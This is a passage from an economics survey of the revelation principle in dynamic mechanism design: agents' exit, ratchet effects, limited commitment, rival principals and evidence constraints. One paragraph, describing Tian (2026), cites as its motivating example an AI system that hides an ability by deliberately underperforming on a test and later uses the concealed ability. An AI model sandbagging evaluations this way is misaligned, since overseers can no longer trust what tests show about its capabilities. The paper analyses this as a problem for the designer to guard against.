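Sugaya and Wolitzky list five classes of games in which the standard revelation principle holds for sequential equilibrium. Only some of them allow agents to leave:

| Class | Defining condition | Does it allow exit? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | There is a single agent besides the mediator | Yes |
| No detectable deviations | Whatever one agent does, the others observe only what they might also have observed on path | Yes, if every departure that others can see might also happen on path |
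| Social learning | Each agent acts once, and his payoff depends only on his action and an unknown state of the world | Only a single chance to leave, with no effect on the others |
| Pure adverse selection | Agents only report, and the mediator takes all actions | No |
| Pure moral hazard | Payoffs in each period depend only on that period's actions, and signals do not affect payoffs | Skipping single periods, but not leaving for good |

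In every class except pure moral hazard, all Nash equilibrium outcomes are also sequential equilibrium outcomes.

The one-agent class includes the buyer, the subscriber and the worker from the earlier sections, as long as their states take finitely many values. With one agent, only his own deviation can lead to an off-path situation. We can replace his plans for such situations with the best available ones without changing anyone else's behaviour.

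Much of the literature on dynamic mechanism design falls under pure adverse selection. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that its authors often cite Myerson's 1986 paper and then consider only direct mechanisms, without quite claiming that this loses no generality. Their theorem justifies the practice for finite models in which agents only report. But staying or leaving is an action, so the theorem does not apply once agents can leave, even if the mechanism is designed so that nobody does.

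A small change can also take a model out of the social learning class. In the 2019 draft, Sugaya and Wolitzky discuss a model by Kremer, Mansour and Perry in which a planner wants commuters to try out different routes. The principle holds because each commuter chooses once and does not slow down the others. If commuters chose repeatedly and caused congestion, the principle might fail for sequential equilibrium. It might fail in the same way for a joint venture whose members can leave in any month and raise the others' costs by leaving.

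For several agents who can leave for good, the principal has to ask when leaving is codominated. In the shared project, where agent 2 leaves if he thinks the project is probably bad, the answer depends on who can know the quality:

- **Agent 1 knows it.** His exit can be bad news, so leaving is not codominated and the threat can work.
- **Nobody learns it until later.** No exit or advice can then carry information about the quality, so leaving is codominated and the threat fails whatever messages the principal uses.
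- **Only the mediator knows it.** Leaving is again not codominated, although agent 1 knows nothing that his exit could reveal.

In the last case, the threat works even with direct communication. The mediator normally advises agent 1 to stay, but with probability 1/k it mistakenly advises him to leave. If he follows this advice, the mediator advises agent 2 to continue when the project is good and to leave when it is bad. If agent 1 mistakenly leaves against advice, which happens with probability 1/k², the mediator always advises agent 2 to leave.

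When agent 2 sees an exit and is told "leave", the most likely explanation is that the mediator made a mistake and the project is bad. For k = 100, he believes that the project is good with probability 0.08, so he leaves. Agent 1 also obeys. If the mediator advises him to stay, he gets 2 by staying and would get 0 by leaving. If it mistakenly advises him to leave, he expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from leaving. The threat failed under Fudenberg and Tirole's condition when agent 1 knew nothing, but that version had no mediator to link his exit to the project's quality.

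Whether leaving is codominated usually depends on the agent's own history as well. Suppose a subscriber can cancel for free before the last month, which costs 6. If the month is worth 10 to him, leaving is codominated. If it is worth 2, staying is codominated. Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof for pure moral hazard works for any game in which the codominated actions in each period are the same for all histories. Models of exit with private states will often violate this condition. The principle may still hold when they do, but this proof does not establish it.

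The failure in the main example may not carry over to exit, because it depends on agent 1's choice being secret, and a principal usually knows who has left. If the mediator could see agent 1's choice, it could recommend punishment whenever he picked the wrong one of A and B, and almost never when he chose C. He could then report his signal after C without fear, and he could not falsely claim to have chosen C. With suitable rates of mistakes, the direct mechanism would work. An agent who has left for good on fixed terms also has nothing to gain by lying afterwards.

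It appears to be an open question whether the principle can fail for sequential equilibrium when leaving is the agents' only action. A counterexample may be easier to find if departures are secret, because an agent who can quit in any of several periods then has more than one deviation it can hide.

All of Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorems require finitely many periods, signals, actions and messages, so they do not cover the models in earlier sections where states vary continuously, such as those that use the envelope theorem, or where the horizon is infinite. Sequential equilibrium has no settled definition for infinite games. Sugaya and Wolitzky conjecture that their result for conditional probability PBE extends to infinite games under suitable technical conditions, but their proof relies on Myerson's characterisation of beliefs as limits of small mistakes, which applies only to finite games.

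## When the principal cannot commit to future terms

A principal who announces the terms for every period at the start may later want to change them, and many principals can. A government cannot bind its successor, and a manager who learns that a worker is fast can raise the worker's quota next year. Suppose that the principal can commit to the current period's terms but sets the next period's terms only when that period begins.

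The one-period proof of the revelation principle fails when the principal cannot commit to future terms. The proof applies the original outcome rule to the messages agents would have sent in the original mechanism, so that rule must stay fixed. If the principal chooses the later terms herself, they depend on what she has learned. Two types might have sent the same message in the original mechanism, leaving her unable to tell them apart. Once they report honestly, she can distinguish them and offers them different terms later, so honest reporting may no longer be in an agent's interest.

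### The ratchet effect

Suppose a seller offers a buyer a service in each of two months. The service is worth either 10 to him in both months or 2 in both, with equal probability, and only he knows which. Providing it costs nothing, neither party discounts the future, and the buyer can leave at any time. If the seller could commit to terms for both months in advance, she would do best to charge 10 each month and serve the buyer only if he values the service at 10. Her expected total revenue would be 10.

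Without commitment, a high buyer who pays 10 in the first month reveals that he is a high buyer and gains nothing in either month. He therefore declines, because if the seller then takes him for a low buyer, next month's price falls to 2 and he gains 8.

Now suppose the seller wants to serve both types in the first month and find out which is which. The low buyer will pay at most 2. A high buyer who passes as low therefore gains 8 this month and 8 next month. If he reveals his type, he will face a price of 10 next month, so he must gain all 16 now. The service is worth only 10 to him, so the seller must pay him 6 to take it.

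But the low buyer can accept this offer too. He gets a service worth 2 and a payment of 6, so he gains 8, and he leaves when the price rises to 10 the next month. He would have gained nothing by being honest, so he accepts, and the seller cannot tell the two types apart.

The low buyer gains from posing as a high buyer only because he can leave. If he had to buy at 10 in the second month, he would lose 8 then and gain nothing overall.

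An exit fee doesn't help if the seller can still set the price in the second month. Suppose anyone who takes the payment and later leaves owes her 8. She can then charge the high buyer 18 in the second month, because paying 18 for a service worth 10 loses him 8, the same as leaving. He foresees this and demands 14 in the first month instead of 6. The low buyer can take the 14, pay the fee and still gain 2 + 14 − 8 = 8.

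The seller can separate the types by refusing to serve the low buyer in the first month. The high buyer then gains only 8 by passing as low, so he will reveal himself at a price of 2, and the low buyer gains nothing by paying that price. The seller earns 12 from the high buyer and 2 from the low one, or 7 on average. She would also earn 7 by charging everyone 2 in the first month, learning nothing, and charging 10 in the second.

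Economists call this problem the ratchet effect, because good performance today leads to tougher terms tomorrow. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole) studies it in centrally planned economies, where planners revise a firm's incentives based on its past output. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

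In Laffont and Tirole's model, a regulator deals with a firm that can quit at any moment. The firm's cost in each of two periods is β − e, where β measures its inefficiency and e is its effort. The regulator sees only the cost, reimburses it and pays the firm an additional amount. Laffont and Tirole prove that if β can take any value in a range, no first-period payment scheme leads the firm to choose a different cost for each value of β.

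To see why, suppose that every type did. The regulator would then know β and leave the firm no profit in the second period. Two deviations matter:

- The firm can copy a slightly less efficient one. Let g be the resulting change in its first-period profit per unit of β. In the second period the regulator overestimates its costs, which earns it 1 per unit, weighted by the discount factor δ. Deterring this requires g + δ ≤ 0.
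- The firm can copy a slightly more efficient one. Its first-period profit changes by −g, and it then quits and loses nothing. Deterring this requires −g ≤ 0.

The two conditions cannot both hold if δ is positive. If the firm could not quit, the regulator's excessive demands would cost it δ per unit after the second deviation. The condition for that deviation would become −g − δ ≤ 0, and g = −δ would satisfy both conditions.

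Separation can be possible with finitely many types, as in the two-month example, but it requires more extreme first-period costs as the number of types grows. Laffont and Tirole's *Comparative Statics of the Optimal Dynamic Incentive Contract* (1987) solves the two-type case, which is already difficult because the regulator may have to guard against each type copying the other. In some equilibria, both types choose randomly between two costs.

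### Telling the truth some of the time

Randomising helps the seller too. Suppose she charges 10 in the first month and the high buyer accepts with probability 3/4. If the buyer declines, the probability that he is high is

(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½) = 0.2.

At this belief, the seller expects to earn 2 in the second month whether she charges 10 or 2, so she is willing to charge 10. The high buyer then gains nothing whether he accepts or declines, so he is willing to randomise. On average, the seller earns 3.75 in the first month and 5 in the second, or 8.75 in total.

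We can describe this as a direct mechanism in which a buyer who reports "high" gets the service for 10 and a buyer who reports "low" gets nothing. Reporting truthfully is a best choice for the high buyer, but he has to lie a quarter of the time. If he never lied, a report of "low" would prove that the buyer was low, next month's price would fall to 2, and the high buyer would want to lie.

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that a principal facing one agent needs only as many messages as there are types. Telling the truth is an optimal strategy for each type, but the agent may still misreport with some probability.

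An argument about averages shows why the principal needs no more messages than there are types. Suppose there are two types and the original mechanism uses three messages, each leading the principal to a different belief. Weighted by the messages' probabilities, these beliefs average to her prior. Some two of them also average to the prior under new weights, so she can drop the third message and have the agent send the other two with the new probabilities. Each remaining message still leads to the same belief and therefore the same response. The agent was indifferent among the messages he used, so his payoff does not change.

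The new weights could change the principal's payoff. But if shifting the weights slightly in one direction hurt her, shifting them in the other direction would help her, so the original equilibrium would not have been the best one for her given what each type of agent gets. The result therefore covers only equilibria that are best for her in this sense.

The result also depends on having a single agent. Bester and Strausz found a counterexample with two agents, only one of whom has private information. Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, restore the result for that case by letting the parties pay each other in advance, but show that it still fails if both agents have private information. In their example, each agent has two types, and the second agent reveals his type only if the principal may remain unsure about the first agent's. The first agent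 needs three messages to create the best amount of doubt. The parties' expected payoffs then add up to 13/8, which no mechanism with two messages per agent can match.

### Letting a device add the noise

In these mechanisms the principal reads the agent's message herself. Bester and Strausz (2003), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, let the agent report to a device instead, which then sends the principal a message that may be random. The device can randomise for the agent, so he can report honestly.

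One of their examples shows why the principal may gain from this. She hires a worker, pays a wage fixed by contract, and then chooses how fast he must work. At speed y, a less able worker produces 10y − y² at a personal cost of y²/5, and a more able one produces 10y − y²/4 at a personal cost of y²/6. The two types are equally likely.

Under the best contract with direct reports, a report of low ability leads to speed 5 and a payment of 5, and a report of high ability leads to speed 10 and a payment of 20. The less able worker sends each report half the time and breaks even on both. The principal earns 27.5 on average.

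Now suppose the device turns half of the reports of low ability into the message "high ability". The principal's beliefs and the speeds she chooses stay the same. But the less able worker no longer chooses the message, so he only has to break even on average. The principal can raise the lower wage to 6.25 and cut the higher one to 18.75. The less able worker then gains 1.25 after one message and loses 1.25 after the other. Both types are willing to report honestly, and the principal earns 28.125.

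These wages work only because the worker must accept or refuse the contract before he knows which message the device will send. If he could quit afterwards, the less able worker would leave whenever he faced the loss of 1.25.

### Beliefs as messages

In Myerson's framework, such a device would recommend an action to the principal. Here the action is next period's mechanism, whose own messages would recommend the mechanism for the period after that, so with an infinite horizon the definition never ends. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, avoid this regress by having the mechanism announce a belief about the agent's type.

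They study one agent whose type never changes. Each period has four steps:

1. The principal offers a mechanism for that period only.
2. The agent accepts or refuses. If he refuses, he gets his outside option for the period, and the principal can make a new offer in the next one.
3. If he accepts, he sends the mechanism a message that the principal does not see.
4. The mechanism draws an allocation and an output message, and both parties see them.

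By the theorem, any PBE of any game of this form has the same outcomes as a PBE in which the principal offers only what Doval and Skreta call canonical mechanisms. In a canonical mechanism, the agent reports his type, and the output message is a probability distribution over types. He accepts every mechanism she offers in equilibrium and reports honestly, and the principal's belief about his type then matches the output distribution. The allocation depends on the report only through that belief, so she cannot tailor it more closely to his type without also learning more about him.

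For the buyer of the monthly service, who is high with probability one half, the seller's plan takes this form:

| Report | Announced probability that he is high | How often | This month | Next month's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3/4 | Service for 10 | 10 |
| High | 0.2 | 1/4 | No service | 10 |
| Low | 0.2 | Always | No service | 10 |

The high buyer now always tells the truth, and the mechanism hides it a quarter of the time.

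To find the best mechanism of this kind, let β(μ|v) be the probability that a report of v leads to the announcement μ. After that announcement, the buyer gets the service with probability q(μ) and pays x(μ), and next month's price is p(μ). A buyer with value v who reports v′ expects

U(v′; v) = Σ_μ β(μ|v′) × [v q(μ) − x(μ) + max{0, v − p(μ)}].

The last term is next month's gain, which cannot be negative because he can leave. The seller maximises her revenue subject to four conditions:

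- Participation requires U(v; v) ≥ 0 for both types.
- Truth-telling requires U(v; v) ≥ U(v′; v). A false report combined with a later departure needs no separate condition, because the last term already allows for it.
- Bayes plausibility requires that each announced belief be the one that Bayes' rule gives. The beliefs must then average out to the prior, as they do here: 3/8 × 1 + 5/8 × 0.2 = ½.
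- The seller's own optimality requires that p(μ) be the price she will want to charge next month. This is 10 if μ is above 0.2 and 2 if it is below, and she is indifferent at 0.2.

The last condition is needed because the seller has limited commitment. If she could fully commit, she could learn the buyer's value and still keep whatever price she had promised.

The mechanism in the table is optimal. It fails to serve a quarter of the high buyers in the first month, which costs the seller 1.25 on average. She could serve them too, either by also serving the low buyers or by letting the announcements reveal everyone's type and accepting a price of 2 for low buyers next month. Either change would recover the 1.25 and bring in another 1 from low buyers, but it would also raise the high buyer's gain from posing as low by 8, which would cost her 4 on average. Her revenue would fall from 8.75 to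 7, the same as under the two simpler plans.

### Refusing the mechanism

Doval and Skreta's proof starts, like Forges's, by building the agent's old strategy into the mechanism. Over several periods, the agent might base his message partly on his earlier ones, which the principal never saw. Those earlier messages do not affect his payoff, so if he acts differently after different past messages, he must be indifferent between these courses of action. Doval and Skreta can therefore replace them with a single strategy that produces the same outcomes and depends only on his type and the public record.

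Besides informing the principal, the old output messages may have randomised the allocation or signalled to both parties which equilibrium to play next. Canonical mechanisms can randomise the allocation directly, and a public random draw each period coordinates the parties on an equilibrium.

As before, the principal can replace a mechanism that the agent might refuse with one that he always accepts, because there is only one agent and she can always give him his outside option herself. The new mechanism also announces the belief she would have formed after a refusal.

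A refusal is then off the equilibrium path, so Bayes' rule does not determine the belief after it. Doval and Skreta therefore treat refusal as a decision outside the mechanism rather than as a report. If it were a report, the belief after it and the beliefs after the other reports would have to average to the prior.

That belief affects what the seller can earn. PBE allows her to conclude from a refusal that the buyer is high, in which case she charges 10 next month. Both types then get zero by refusing, which is why zero appears in the participation condition. If she concluded that he was low, she would charge 2, and a high buyer could gain 8 by refusing in the first month. He would therefore reject the plan in the table, which leaves him nothing. In this model PBE restricts the principal as well as the agent, because she is now a player whose later offers must be optimal for her.

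A refusal in this model lasts one period, but the model can still represent permanent exit because the allocations available in a period may depend on earlier allocations. It is enough to make the outside option the only allocation available after a refusal, and to treat a month without service as a different allocation.

Hiding the buyer's report from the seller can improve on posted prices. Skreta showed in 2006 that a seller who has one durable good and two periods to sell it does best by posting a price in each period, if she sees the buyer's messages. Doval and Skreta find that with canonical mechanisms, which hide the report from her, a patient seller can do better by rationing, under some conditions on the buyer's possible values. In the first period, a buyer with a high value gets the good for certain, while one with a value in a middle range gets it only with some probability. If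 the good isn't sold, the seller cannot tell whether the buyer's value is in the middle range or below it, so she has less reason to cut the price in the second period.

The theorem also has a version for types that vary continuously. A 2020 draft of the paper extends it to types that change over time, with payoffs in each period that depend only on the current type and allocation. In that extension, the agent reports his current type.

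### Keeping the report secret for longer

A canonical mechanism makes its announcement immediately. *A Mediator Approach to Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Lomys and Yamashita, 2022) shows that new outcomes become possible if a mediator can instead store the agent's report and disclose it later.

Doval and Skreta's main application is the sale of a durable good over an unlimited number of periods. According to the Coase conjecture, a very patient seller without commitment sells immediately at the lowest value any buyer places on the good, because buyers wait for the price cuts they know she will make. In a companion paper, they found that the conjecture still holds when the seller can use their mechanisms.

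The Coase conjecture fails with Lomys and Yamashita's mediator. In the seller's best equilibrium, she gives the high buyer a discount in the first period and then charges his full value until a deadline, when the mediator reveals the buyer's type. She is reluctant to cut the price before then because she will soon be able to charge any remaining buyer his full value. The high buyer knows this, so he gains little by waiting.

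Limited commitment does not always reduce the seller's profit. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) considers a data broker whose best menu with commitment would serve every type of customer. The broker can offer this menu in the first period, and the market clears immediately. The monthly service is different because the same buyer returns, so the seller can still use what she has learned about him.

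A principal who can commit may also fail to benefit if nobody else knows she can. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) shows that when the principal's power to commit is her private information, she achieves only what she could with the least commitment.

### One principal and many agents

A single buyer can do little to punish a seller who exploits what he has told her. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) shows that a large group of agents can sometimes punish a principal who does this. The model has a continuum of agents, each of whom is permanently efficient or inefficient. In every period, the principal offers a standard contract to agents who have not revealed their type. She also invites efficient agents to reveal their type in return for better terms over several periods. She can break these promises, but everyone sees if she does, and no agent reveals their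 type again. Agents can quit for good in any period.

Let R be the share of agents who have already come forward, and let π_E and π_I be the largest surplus per period from an efficient and an inefficient agent. The principal keeps her promises only if her expected profit from doing so is at least

R π_E + (1 − R) π_I,

which is what she would get by exploiting the agents she knows to be efficient and treating all the others as inefficient. This formula assumes that efficient agents are not too common.

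The principal must therefore always have something left to learn. If there were a last period in which agents came forward, she would stop paying rewards after it, so those agents would not come forward. In the best mechanism that reveals any information, some efficient agents come forward in every period, and all of them eventually do.

The agents' right to leave determines how the principal pays them. She would like to pay each agent his whole reward at once, because she would then owe less later and be less tempted to break her word. But an inefficient agent could claim to be efficient, collect the reward and quit. Ekmekci and colleagues call this a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy, and the low buyer used it to gain 8. To prevent it, the principal pays no more in any period than an inefficient agent's cost of doing the work. If the agents are patient, one such payment is not enough, so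 she spreads the reward over several periods. During this time the agent works more than the efficient amount, so she can pay him more per period. Afterwards she pays him only his own cost.

The scheme is worthwhile only if the two types differ enough. In one example, output q is worth 2√q, and each unit costs an inefficient agent 3. If each unit costs an efficient agent 2, the largest possible surplus is ½ with an efficient agent and ⅓ with an inefficient one, so knowing that an agent is efficient is worth 0.17 per period. By Ekmekci and colleagues' formula, keeping the promises costs at least 0.14 per period, so a patient principal can get agents to reveal their types. If an efficient agent's unit cost is 2.5, the information is worth only 0.07 and the promises cost at least 0.085. The principal then does best to offer everyone the same contract, without learning their types.

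With a fixed, finite group of patient agents, the scheme unravels. Some agent would be the last to come forward, and the principal would have no reason to reward him, so he would stay silent. The agent before him would then be the last, and would stay silent for the same reason, and so on. The scheme can work if new agents keep replacing old ones, because the principal then always has more to learn.

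Ekmekci and colleagues consider only mechanisms in which efficient agents come forward over time. They know of no revelation principle for their setting that would justify this restriction. Doval and Skreta's theorem covers a single agent. An extension to several agents would have to track the principal's beliefs about all of them at once, since those beliefs could jointly determine what each agent gets.

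## Other outcomes that truthful direct mechanisms miss

A principal who can commit and considers only direct mechanisms still assumes that the agents will play her preferred equilibrium, that no rival is making them offers, that they can report any state, and that they maximise expected payoffs. If one of these assumptions fails, truthful direct mechanisms may no longer be enough. Most research on these failures concerns one-shot games, so applying it to agents who can leave over time requires some inference.

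### When everyone may leave at once

*What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that direct mechanisms can also have unwanted extra equilibria when they recommend actions. In an adaptation of one of the paper's examples, two partners decide simultaneously whether to stay in a venture. One is the anchor and the other is the follower. Each partner is equally likely to be the anchor, and only the mediator knows who is.

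| Role | Payoff if both stay | Payoff if only he stays | Payoff if he leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Follower | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The principal wants both to stay, so the direct mechanism advises both to stay. A partner who expects the other to stay gets 1 by staying, so obedience is an equilibrium. But a partner who expects the other to leave gets ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1 by staying, so he leaves too. The mechanism therefore has a second equilibrium in which both ignore the advice and leave.

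The mediator can remove this equilibrium by also telling the partners their roles. The anchor then stays regardless of what he expects the follower to do, and the follower, knowing this, stays too. The earlier argument for withholding information does not account for such extra equilibria.

In this adaptation, the mediator could also reveal the roles in code, by saying "leave" to the follower and expecting him to stay. Whitmeyer's game rules this out by making the desired action random. The mediator then needs both recommendations to tell the agents what to do, so neither is left to signal their roles.

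Whitmeyer proves that obedient recommendations are enough in every finite simultaneous-move game with incomplete information if and only if the principal judges a mechanism by its best equilibrium. With complete information, they are also enough for a principal who judges a mechanism by its worst equilibrium. The agents can always ignore the mediator and play any Nash equilibrium of the game without one, so no messages can guarantee her more than her payoff in the worst of those equilibria, and obedient recommendations can guarantee her that much. But a principal who averages the best and worst payoffs may still need other messages.

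In a bank run, depositors who do not need their money withdraw it because they expect others to do so. Peck and Shell showed in 2003 that a run can be an equilibrium even under the best direct mechanism. Andolfatto and colleagues explained in a 2014 draft that runs are difficult to prevent because the bank cannot tell whether depositors are withdrawing because of psychology or real need. In *Preventing bank runs* (2017), Andolfatto, Nosal and Sultanum propose an indirect mechanism that removes the run equilibrium.

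In a direct mechanism, a depositor reports only his own need for cash. The indirect mechanism also gives him a reason to report rumours of a run, and the bank threatens to suspend payments depending on what depositors report. If the bank can commit and the parameters meet weak conditions, the indirect mechanism has a unique equilibrium outcome, which can be arbitrarily close to the best feasible one. This result bears directly on exit because withdrawing early is a way of leaving.

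Changing what the depositors know about each other can also help. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) shows that in a bank-run game with two depositors, making their private signals more correlated can eliminate the equilibrium with the most withdrawals.

A principal who can use payments freely may not need extra messages. In the companion paper on the revelation principle, Whitmeyer assumes that the agents' types are independent, that each agent's payoff depends on no one's type but his own, and that money enters payoffs additively. The principal can then get arbitrarily close to any equilibrium payoff with a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful.

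The method works like a bet between the agents. Suppose each of two agents is equally likely to have a high or a low type. Agent 2 pays agent 1 a fixed amount if their reports match, and agent 1 pays agent 2 the same amount if they differ. If one agent is honest, he reports "high" half the time, so the other's expected gain from the bet is zero whatever he reports. Honest reporting therefore remains an equilibrium.

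If agent 2 reported "high" more often, agent 1 would do the same to win, and agent 2 would then want to switch to "low". With large enough stakes, both must report "high" about half the time in any equilibrium. Each agent then faces nearly the same mix of reports as he would if the other were honest, so he does best to be honest.

Whitmeyer's mechanism satisfies an interim participation constraint, but the model has only one period. The bets probably would not work if agents could leave before paying. The stakes may have to be large, and an agent who learned that he had lost would leave unless the principal held a deposit.

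### Rival principals

A direct mechanism can also fail because an agent has useful information that is not part of his type. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, the agents know which type agent 2 is more likely to have, but the principal does not. The principal and agent 1 want a decision that suits agent 2's type, while agent 2 prefers the same decision whatever his type. The principal can get the best available decision by letting agent 1 choose. A direct mechanism can't achieve this, because agent 1 has only one possible type to report and agent 2 will report whatever gets him his preferred decision. The principal can fix this by having the agents report what they know about the probabilities as well as their types.

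Competition between principals creates the same problem, because agents know what rival principals have offered. A traveller may want a hotel room only if an airline has sold him a ticket. His tastes are the same with or without the ticket, so a hotel that asks only about his tastes cannot tell whether he wants the room.

When several principals deal with a single agent, each can post a menu and let him choose. A direct mechanism can achieve the same result if the agent reports enough information. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) examines a proposal by Pavan and Calzolari in which the agent reports both his type and the outcomes he has obtained from the other principals. Ordinary direct mechanisms may recover only part of a principal's equilibrium menu, but these longer reports can recover all of it if the menu has no more items than there are possible outcomes with the other principals.

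With several agents, a principal may gain by telling them different things about her mechanism. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) call this private disclosure in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*. For example, an auctioneer might reveal the reserve price to only some bidders.

In their first example, principal 1 chooses A or B and principal 2 chooses X or Y. Two situations, L and H, are equally likely. Agents 1 and 2 know which one has occurred, but agent 3 does not. All three agents get the same payoff:

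| Situation | Principal 1 chooses | Principal 2 gets | Each agent gets after X | Each agent gets after Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | A | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| L | B | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| H | A | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| H | B | 5 | 1 | 8 |

Principal 1 loses whatever principal 2 gains, so she wants to choose A in L and B in H. She has to learn from the agents whether the situation is L or H. Without private disclosures, there is an equilibrium in which she makes the choices she wants and principal 2 gets only 5.

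Suppose principal 2 now picks X or Y at random, with X more likely, and tells only agent 1 which she picked. In situation L, if agent 1 learns that she picked Y, he prefers B because it gives him 4.5 instead of 1. Principal 1 can therefore limit principal 2's payoff to 5 only if agent 1's messages have no effect. Agent 3 can't tell principal 1 the situation because he doesn't know it. Agent 2 knows it, but he thinks X is more likely and so prefers A in both situations.

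Attar and colleagues show that principal 2 can guarantee herself a payoff of at least 5⅙ in this way. If she had told agent 2 as well, principal 1 could have checked the agents' reports against each other and limited her payoff to 5.

Private disclosures can also help principals coordinate. In another example, two principals each earn 10 if their decisions fit together and suit a situation that only agent 2 knows. Principal 2 sends each of two agents the number 1 or 2. She takes one decision if the numbers match and another if they differ. The numbers match with probability 2/3 whichever number an agent receives, so neither agent learns anything about her decision from his own number. Both agents report their numbers to principal 1, who can then work out principal 2's decision and choose one that fits.

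This keeps agent 2 honest about the situation. In one of the two situations, he gets 3 from telling the truth if the numbers match and 7.5 if they differ. If he lies, he gets 5 if they match and 3.5 if they differ. Both options average 4.5, so he is willing to tell the truth. If he knew the numbers matched, he would lie. Attar and colleagues prove that without private disclosures, no equilibrium gives both principals 10, however many messages the agents can send.

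Having each agent report an extended type to each principal restores a revelation principle. The extended type consists of the agent's own type and everything the other principals have told him privately. When signals and messages are rich enough, every PBE outcome also arises in a PBE where agents report their extended types honestly on path. Further rounds of communication add no new outcomes.

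The theorem does not cover an agent who leaves one principal for another, because the agents in this model only send messages. But the result suggests how competition would complicate exit. With one principal, an agent's outside option is usually a fixed part of the game. If he can leave for a rival, the rival designs that option and may have described it only to him. A principal who asks the agent only for his state would then not learn what he could get by leaving.

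### Lies that some agents cannot tell

Agents sometimes have to support their reports with a document or a test. This helps the principal if it rules out the lies she needs to prevent. In the buyer example, the seller could earn at most 5.25 because H could pose as L. If L can prove his type, perhaps with a student card, she can charge each type his average value in advance and earn 6. If only H can prove his type, she gains nothing, because H can withhold the proof and pose as L.

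Restrictions on lying can also make the revelation principle fail. Suppose job applicants have skill level 1, 2 or 3 and can exaggerate by at most one level. A firm wants to hire those at levels 2 and 3. It can do so by hiring only those who claim level 3, because applicants at level 2 will exaggerate and those at level 1 cannot claim more than level 2.

No truthful direct mechanism can produce this outcome, because it would have to hire applicants who reported level 2, and applicants at level 1 would then report level 2 as well. The usual proof fails because the direct mechanism it constructs would send the message "level 3" for anyone who reported level 2, including applicants at level 1, who could not have sent that message themselves.

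Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, proves a revelation principle for cases in which agents can withhold evidence but not fabricate it. The motivating example is an AI system that can hide an ability by underperforming on a test but cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks. Each type τ has a claim set C(τ) in each period, containing every type whose claims it could support. Two rules apply:

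- Every type can report itself.
- If one type can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, then the first can also pass as the third.

The applicants violate the second rule, since someone at level 1 can pass as level 2 but not as level 3.

The original mechanism can use any messages, provided that a type that can pass as another can also send all of the other type's messages. If M(τ) is the set of messages available to type τ, then M(τ̂) must lie within M(τ) whenever τ̂ is in τ's claim set, C(τ). Tian proves that, under this condition, a mechanism can produce an outcome in equilibrium if and only if a direct mechanism can do so when the agent can report only types in his claim set and is honest and obedient. As in Forges's proof, the direct mechanism simulates the original messages. The condition ensures that anyone who can tell a lie in the direct mechanism could also have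 sent the corresponding message in the original one.

After reporting, the agent learns more and chooses an action in private. An agent who has hidden an ability still has it, so he may use it later. Tian therefore distinguishes the actions an agent is capable of from those the principal authorises, and the agent can choose only actions in both sets. Incentive compatibility must rule out plans in which the agent conceals an ability and later uses it in an authorised way.

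One-sided evidence also changes the envelope formula for how an agent's payoff rises with his state. If he can understate his state but not overstate it, the principal can reward high states more generously because agents in lower states can't claim them. His payoff can therefore rise faster than under the usual formula, but not more slowly.

Tian's model covers many periods, but the agent decides only once, at the start, whether to participate. One could model later exit by treating leaving as an action that every type can take and the principal must always authorise. The direct mechanism copies the original mechanism's authorisations, so the proof appears to extend to later exit, although Tian does not work this out.

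### Agents who do not maximise expected payoffs

If an agent's old strategy involved chance, Forges's mediator randomises for him. This changes nothing for an agent who maximises his expected payoff, because a coin toss between two options that are each worth 2 is itself worth 2. In cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992 to describe how people choose under risk, a coin toss between two equally valued options can be worth more or less than either, because people weight probabilities unevenly when they value a gamble.

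Phade and Anantharam (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, show that the revelation principle can then fail. In one of their examples, an agent can choose between two gambles and a certain payoff of 1.99. Gamble a gives him 4.60 or 0 with equal probability, and gamble b gives him 3.30 or 1 with equal probability. He treats a probability of ¼ as 0.308, ½ as 0.435 and ¾ as 0.585. To value a gamble, he starts with the lowest payoff and adds each further gain multiplied by the weighted probability of getting at least that much:

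- Gamble a is worth 0.435 × 4.60 = 2.
- Gamble b is worth 1 + 0.435 × 2.30 = 2.

The agent prefers either gamble to the certain payoff, so in one equilibrium he tosses a coin to choose between them. If he had another type, he would choose the certain payoff.

A direct mechanism that reproduces this behaviour has to toss the coin after he reports. When he reports, he therefore faces four equally likely payoffs of 0, 1, 3.30 and 4.60. He values this combination at

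0.585 × 1 + 0.435 × 2.30 + 0.308 × 1.30 ≈ 1.985,

which is less than 1.99. He therefore reports the other type to get the certain payoff.

The dominant-strategy version of the principle also fails. A report may be best against every report the others could make, but not when the agent is unsure which they will make. Suppose that when this agent reports honestly, one report by another agent leads to gamble a and another leads to gamble b, each worth 2 to him. If he thinks the two reports are equally likely, honesty gives him the combination of a and b, which is worth 1.985, and he would rather lie.

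Phade and Anantharam repair the principle for Bayesian Nash equilibrium by letting a mediator send each agent a private message before the agent reports. In the example, the mediator tosses the coin first and tells the agent the result. The agent then knows that an honest report will get him a particular gamble worth 2, so he reports honestly. They prove that if a mechanism with such messages can produce an outcome in Bayesian Nash equilibrium, then so can one in which agents report their types honestly, whatever messages they receive.

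The mediator's messages may have to be private. In an example with two agents, agent 1 is willing to be honest only if he knows the result of a coin toss. Agent 2 gets −33 from lying. Honesty gives him −32.94 if he does not know the result and −33.48 if he does, so he is honest only if the mediator keeps the result from him.

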